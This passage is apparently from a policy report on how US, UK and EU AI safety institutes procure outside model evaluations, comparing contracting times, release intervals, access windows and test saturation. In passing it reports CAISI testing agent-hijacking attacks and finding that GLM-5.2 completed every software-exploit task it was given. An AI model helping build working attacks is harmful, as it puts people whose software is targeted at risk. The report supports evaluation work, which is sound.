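Money that doesn't expire is the most useful protection, and NIST already has it. It lets the center wait for the right model instead of rushing to spend before 30 September, and it probably paid for SecureBio's order during the shutdown. But it gives Congress less control, and lawmakers may cut an agency's next budget if they see a large unspent balance. UK AISI would benefit more from this kind of funding, since so much of its outside work has ended on 31 March.

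Both institutes can also pay for work before a date that might disrupt it. If CAISI funded a red-team contract for a full year each September, with instructions the team could follow with little supervision, the team could probably keep working through a funding lapse in October. At $40,000 a month, this would cost $480,000, nearly 5% of the center's $10 million, and much of it would be wasted if few models arrived.

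Options are cheaper because the buyer pays only if it uses them. But options, such as the one-year extensions in NIST's chemical and biological agreements, don't reserve money, and using one may require a new approval. A supplier that has to fix its prices years ahead will also charge more to cover the risk.

Planning earlier takes little effort, but it requires guesses about future models. In June 2026, NIST was already working on its budget request for fiscal year 2028, which ends in September 2028. Nobody could list the tests needed for models more than two years away. The center could reasonably ask for a general sum for outside testing, get approvals for the whole program at once, and choose the tests later.

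Another agency can sometimes supply the money. NIST received $4.3 million from the General Services Administration in 2025 to modernize its computer systems, and it regularly gets $1.5 million from the Justice Department for law enforcement standards. The Defense or Energy Department could pay for biological evaluations in the same way. The two agencies would first have to negotiate an agreement, and the paying agency would expect its own questions to take priority. If the paying agency used one-year money under the general law on such transfers, NIST would have to commit the funds before they expired or return them, so it would face a September deadline that doesn't apply to its own money.

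## Contracting times compared with the intervals between model releases

Budget dates and approvals account for part of the time a purchase takes. How much the delay matters depends on how many new models come out in the meantime and whether the institute needed the purchase for a particular one.

### A release calendar

The calendar below dates each new numbered version of a developer's main model from the day the public could first use it, either by downloading it or through the developer's own service. It leaves out limited previews, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and smaller or cheaper versions. Several dates come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares that open-weight model with its American and Chinese rivals. Some models have no known release date, only a date by which they were already out.

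| Developer | Model | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | By the end of April 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | By 17 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | By 8 July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | By 8 July 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | By 18 August 2026 |

All eight releases fell within 260 days, so the average interval between them was at most 37 days. The true figure is lower, because the calendar stops in August and omits Google and several Chinese developers. OpenAI's numbering also suggests two more versions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Counting those would lower the average to 29 days.

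The intervals between releases are longer for each developer by itself. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 within 63 days. Anthropic released two new versions of Opus in at most 157 days, an average of at most 79 days per version. OpenAI averaged at most 66 days between releases if it skipped no version numbers. With only one to three intervals per developer, a median would be no more informative than these averages.

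A single model can have two release dates. *GLM 5.2*, a results page from the testing company Vals AI, dates that model's release to 13 June, three days before NIST's date. Z.ai may have offered the model through its own service before publishing the trained parameters. It did so with the next version, GLM-5.3, promising the parameters within two weeks, according to SemiAnalysis. A three-day difference hardly affects an average release interval of a month, but it is a tenth of a 30-day access window.

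### How long the purchases took

The table lists how long the main purchases and agreements took. These periods start and end at different points in the process because the governments published different dates.

| Purchase or agreement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Carnegie Mellon grant | Call, 4 March 2024, if under that notice | Announcement, 24 September 2024 | 204 |
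| NIST, chemical and biological agreements | First notice, 2 April 2025 | Award, 14 August 2025 | 134 |
| NIST, first order under those agreements | Request for quotations, 22 April 2025 | Order, 17 October 2025 | 178 |
| NIST, model hosting (planned) | First notice, 24 February 2026 | Latest planned award, 30 June 2026 | 126 |
| US center and Scale AI, joint research | Agreement announced, February 2025 | Benchmark published, 28 October 2026 | About 20 months |
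| Defense Innovation Unit, average | Company's proposal arrives | Award | About 172 |
| DSIT, chemical and biological tender | Notice, 13 August 2024 | Award, 10 February 2025 | 181 |
| DSIT, capture-the-flag call-off | Bids due, 22 August 2024 | Award, 3 December 2024 | 103 |
| DSIT, evaluation fund call-off | Bids due, 9 October 2024 | Award, 21 October 2024 | 12 |
| DSIT, direct award for an AI safety report | Transparency notice, 23 April 2025 | Earliest signature, 2 June 2025 | 40 |
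| DSIT, direct award to the National Physical Laboratory | Transparency notice, 7 January 2026 | Signature, 21 January 2026 | 14 |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project grants | Call, 30 July 2025 | Announcement, February 2026 | 186 to 213 |
| European Commission, CBRN lot | Call, 10 July 2025 | Winner announced, 2 February 2026 | 207 |

The 40-day award was for the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat UK AISI hosts. According to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), the institute needed an organisation to recruit, employ and pay the report's specialists. DSIT valued the contract at £720,000. It published its first two notices 26 days apart, although British law allows a buyer to publish them together. The standstill took up the remaining 14 days.

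Counting from the first purchase notice also leaves out earlier work. NIST had asked possible suppliers of chemical and biological evaluations to describe their skills by 13 November 2024. After that deadline, it took 140 days to announce the purchase, another 134 to make the agreements and another 64 to place the first known paid order, a total of 338 days. The change of government may explain some of the wait, because the 2024 request cited an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

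### Are these times unusual?

American officials measure "procurement administrative lead time", which runs from the request for offers to the award. The GAO found that the median for Defense Department contracts and orders above $250,000 fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 in 2022, Federal News Network reported. By the same measure, NIST's chemical and biological purchase took 114 days, more than three times the 2022 median.

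That comparison is somewhat unfair to NIST. The defense figures include orders under existing contracts, and GAO found that lead times varied with the contract's value and type, the level of competition and what was bought. A repeat order for a familiar service should be quicker than a first purchase of tests for biological weapons knowledge. High-value competitive purchases took 322 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards*. NIST's purchase was small by defense standards but new and technically difficult, so a time between the two figures isn't surprising.

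In the EU, the average time that public buyers took to decide, normally counted from the bid deadline to the award, rose from 62.5 days in 2011 to 96.4 days in 2021, according to slides on the EU auditors' findings from Chaire EPPP (2024), a research group in Paris. The auditors found that a 2014 reform meant to simplify purchasing had not shortened decision times. Their figures cover national, regional and local authorities rather than the Commission. FAR.AI, which won the Commission's CBRN lot, announced its selection 161 days after bids were due. That is much longer than the average, though the Commission may have decided earlier.

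One EU agency, the European Food Safety Authority, took about as long as the Commission. It published *Assistance for statistical analyses and related data management* (2025), a tender for help with statistics and AI, on 7 March 2025 and awarded it 196 days later, on 19 September. The agency had expected to publish the tender on 2 December 2024, so suppliers waited an extra 95 days for it. The tender's estimated value was €17.8 million, almost twice that of the Commission's whole tender.

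The closest British comparison is a single contract of similar size, a £1.5 million call-off for trial AI services won by Faculty (Contracts Finder, *AI Proof of Concept Services to Support EU Reset*, 2025). The award came on 11 August 2025, 41 days after bids closed on 1 July. The median for UK AISI's five call-offs was 30 days. One contract can't establish a national norm, but it gives no reason to think that UK AISI buys unusually slowly.

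### How many models come out during one purchase

The expected number of releases during a purchase is the lead time divided by the average interval between releases:

N = L / R

In the formula, L is the length of the purchase and R is the mean interval between releases, both in days. R has to be the mean rather than the median because releases can come in clusters. If the intervals are 5, 5, 5 and 105 days, the median is 5 but the mean is 30. About six releases would then occur during a 178-day purchase, but using the median would give 36.

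For the 178 days from NIST's request for quotations to its first order, different intervals give these results:

| Average interval | Where it comes from | Expected releases in 178 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Assumed, for a very busy period | 12.7 |
| 29 days | The calendar, plus OpenAI's two implied versions | 6.1 |
| 37 days | The calendar as it stands | 4.8 |
| 63 days | Z.ai alone | 2.8 |
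| 79 days | Anthropic alone | 2.3 |

The calendar's intervals between releases are upper limits, so the model counts beside them are minimums. An institute that buys at NIST's pace should expect at least five important models to appear before its first order, and two or three from a single developer. On average, fewer than one would appear during a direct award that takes 14 days.

This is a good argument against waiting until a model has been released to start a purchase. But once a standing agreement is in place, only the time it takes to place an order under it matters for later models.

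### How long testing takes

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives the clearest public record of testing time. CAISI (2026) completed the assessment on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model, and published it on 17 July, 31 days after the release. GLM-5.3 was out by 18 August, so the published assessment covered Z.ai's newest model for at most 32 days.

Before testing the model, CAISI downloaded its parameters and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using a service from Z.ai or another company. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores to rule out a faulty setup. The setup affected the scores, since the model scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

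The capability tests covered hacking, programming, science and mathematics. CAISI also tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent, developed new attacks with an automated system, and checked whether the model would help with harmful requests. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software.

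CAISI had made five of the nine capability tests itself, and companies or universities had made the other four. It credits none to a contractor, though contractors may have contributed to the five it calls its own. CAISI could finish in 22 days because it already had the tests.

The independent firm Artificial Analysis was even faster. It published *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) on 17 June, one day after the date NIST gives for the model's release. The firm may have had earlier access, and it didn't publish anything like CAISI's work on hijacking and safeguards, but its results show that ready-made tests take very little time to run.

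The 22 days are therefore a fair guide to how long a broad assessment with existing tests takes, though one could take less time. CAISI was assessing a model that anyone could already download, so it did not have to finish within a limited access period, and its staff may have had more urgent work. That figure is not a guide to the length of an uplift study, which needs volunteers and perhaps ethical approval.

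### Fitting an order into an access window

An agreement can serve an unreleased model only if

O + T ≤ W

where O is the order time, T is the testing time and W is the access window. The next table uses 30 days for W, the limit in the executive order on models with advanced cyber skills, and CAISI's 22 days for T. That leaves eight days to place an order.

| How the institute orders | Order time | Order plus testing | Fits 30 days? |
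|---|---|---|---|
| Option with a price already agreed | 3 days, assumed | 25 days | Yes |
| New British direct award above the threshold | At least 10 days | At least 32 days | No |
| British call-off at its fastest | 22 days | 44 days | No |
| NIST's first order, if all 64 days were order time | 64 days | 86 days | No |

The last row is a worst case because it counts all the time from the award of NIST's agreements to SecureBio's order, and NIST may have had no job to order before then. Federal Compass' *Commerce Award* dates the order to 17 October 2025.

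Advance warning from a developer helps a great deal. If it tells the institute two weeks beforehand that a model is coming, the institute can use those two weeks to place the order. The condition becomes

O + T ≤ W + A

where A is the number of days' warning. With 14 days' warning, the direct award in the table would fit easily and the fastest call-off would just fit, with 44 days needed and 44 available. This depends on the buyer being able to describe the work before seeing the model, and on the developer keeping to its schedule. An institute might get this warning more cheaply than a change in purchasing law, since it could ask for it in its access agreements.

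If the institute misses the window before release, it can still usefully test the model afterward, and the developer may be able to improve the safeguards on a model that it runs itself. The developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a late red team is a bigger loss for such a model. In GLM-5.2's case, though, the public record shows no period of access before release.

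### Is procurement too slow?

Contracting is clearly too slow for some jobs. An institute that wants outsiders to attack one unreleased model, but has no agreement in place, will normally miss the window for testing it. Even DSIT's 14-day award to the National Physical Laboratory would have used up almost half of that window before anyone started work.

But most purchases so far weren't for one model. NIST ordered cyber evaluation tasks from Analygence, a small Maryland company, for up to $2.1 million, about six times the value of SecureBio's order. The center could use the tasks on any number of models. According to HigherGov (2025), the work ran for a year from 1 September 2025. NIST used an existing set of contracts for cybersecurity services and received two bids.

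The same is true of the model host that NIST looked for in 2026, and of the test data it asked about in September 2025. NIST (2025) wanted data on subjects from fraud and chemical weapons to flattery, political preferences and whether a model takes an opportunity to deceive its user. All of this data could be used for several generations of models, although some questions would need replacing. The chemical and biological agreements are more mixed. Of the six tasks in NIST's 2024 request, three were to write questions or develop methods, and the other three (red-teaming, uplift studies, and evaluations before and after release) all need a model.

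The institutes also kept testing despite slow contracting. According to NIST, the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026. One of its reports, on several DeepSeek models, came out in September 2025, after NIST had made the chemical and biological agreements but before it placed the first known order.

That count is limited evidence because it doesn't show how deep the evaluations were or which tests the center had to leave out. The GLM-5.2 assessment may be an example. CAISI measured whether the model would answer sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but notes that this test doesn't measure accuracy. The other tests included general science questions, some on biology, but none was described as measuring whether the model could give correct help with a biological weapon. NIST had been trying to buy tests on that subject since 2024.

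The center may have run such tests and kept the results private, with good reason, since attackers could use a high score to choose which free model to download. SecureBio may also have delivered useful questions by then. The gap in the public assessment therefore doesn't prove that slow buying left a gap in the testing, but such a gap would be most likely in biology, because the center has so few other ways to get the expertise.

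On balance, procurement is too slow for red-teaming, uplift studies and urgent expert advice, but mostly fast enough for question sets and software. The institutes can do work themselves instead of relying on fast contracts only while they have enough staff. If CAISSI can't hire, it will need more outside help at short notice.

### How much of a test's useful life is lost

A reusable test can still arrive after newer models have made it uninformative. Suppose a test stays informative for U months after its design is final, and the purchase takes L months from that point. The purchase then uses up L / U of the test's useful life, or all of it if L is at least as long as U.

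The difficult part is choosing U. A test becomes "saturated", and stops being informative, when the best models all score close to the maximum. In CAISI's main comparison, all five models scored between 90% and 96% on GPQA Diamond, an older test made up of graduate-level science questions. GLM-5.2 got 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 got 90.9%, so the test could not separate them. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GLM-5.2 only 41.7%.

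Two of the mathematics tests use questions named for 2025 competitions, and by July 2026 every model in the comparison had scored at least 95% on both. Those questions therefore lost most of their value within about 18 months, and perhaps much sooner.

The tests that CAISI dropped give a shorter estimate. By July 2026, about nine months after its September 2025 DeepSeek report, CAISI listed six of the report's tests as "historical". But one of the six was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions on which Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.2 only 40%. CAISI must have dropped that test for some reason other than it being too easy, such as cost or leaked answers. Nine months is therefore a better estimate of how long CAISI used these tests than of how long they could have been useful.

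Progress between two versions of one model suggests a similar range. GLM-5.2 scored 12 points more than GLM-5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam. If Z.ai's models gained another 12 points every 63 days, they would reach 90% in about nine months. On TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, GLM-5.2 gained 16 points to reach 78%, so another gain of that size would put the next version above 90%. These straight-line forecasts are crude, but they show how strongly U depends on the test's initial difficulty.

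With U between 9 and 18 months, the delays in earlier purchases would cost the following shares:

| Delay after the design is fixed | U = 9 months | U = 12 months | U = 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days, NIST's award to first order | 23% | 18% | 12% |
| 103 days, DSIT's capture-the-flag call-off | 38% | 28% | 19% |
| 178 days, NIST's request for quotations to first order | 65% | 49% | 32% |
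| 338 days, NIST's market research to first order | All | 93% | 62% |

NIST almost certainly didn't fix its questions at the start, because its agreements left the details of each job to the individual order. The last two rows are therefore less alarming than they would otherwise be. A test starts to become outdated only when the buyer or the author can no longer make it harder. For SecureBio's order, that point probably came in October 2025 or later, so the months spent on setup delayed the center but didn't make the questions obsolete.

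The time needed to write the test adds to the contracting time. If the design is fixed before a 64-day order delay and the supplier then takes three months to write the test, a test with a 12-month life has lost about 43% of that life by delivery. In such a case, the writing time may well matter more than the contracting time.

Scale AI's chemistry test is a counterexample. It came out 20 months after the joint research agreement, longer than any value of U in the table, yet the best model scored only about 67%. Scale and the government chose the subject and questions after making the agreement, so the test was less than 20 months old when it came out.

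Old results also remain useful after a test is saturated. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model on one scale. A gain of 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%. CAISI still uses results from the six historical tests in these estimates, so they help show how fast models have improved even when nobody runs the tests on new models.

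A score near the maximum on a test of dangerous knowledge is itself a finding, because the institute can no longer use the test to argue that the model lacks that knowledge. The institute then needs harder questions or a laboratory study to find out how much the knowledge helps someone do harm. A buyer can prepare for this by ordering questions in batches and setting each batch's difficulty only after trying the previous batch on the newest models.
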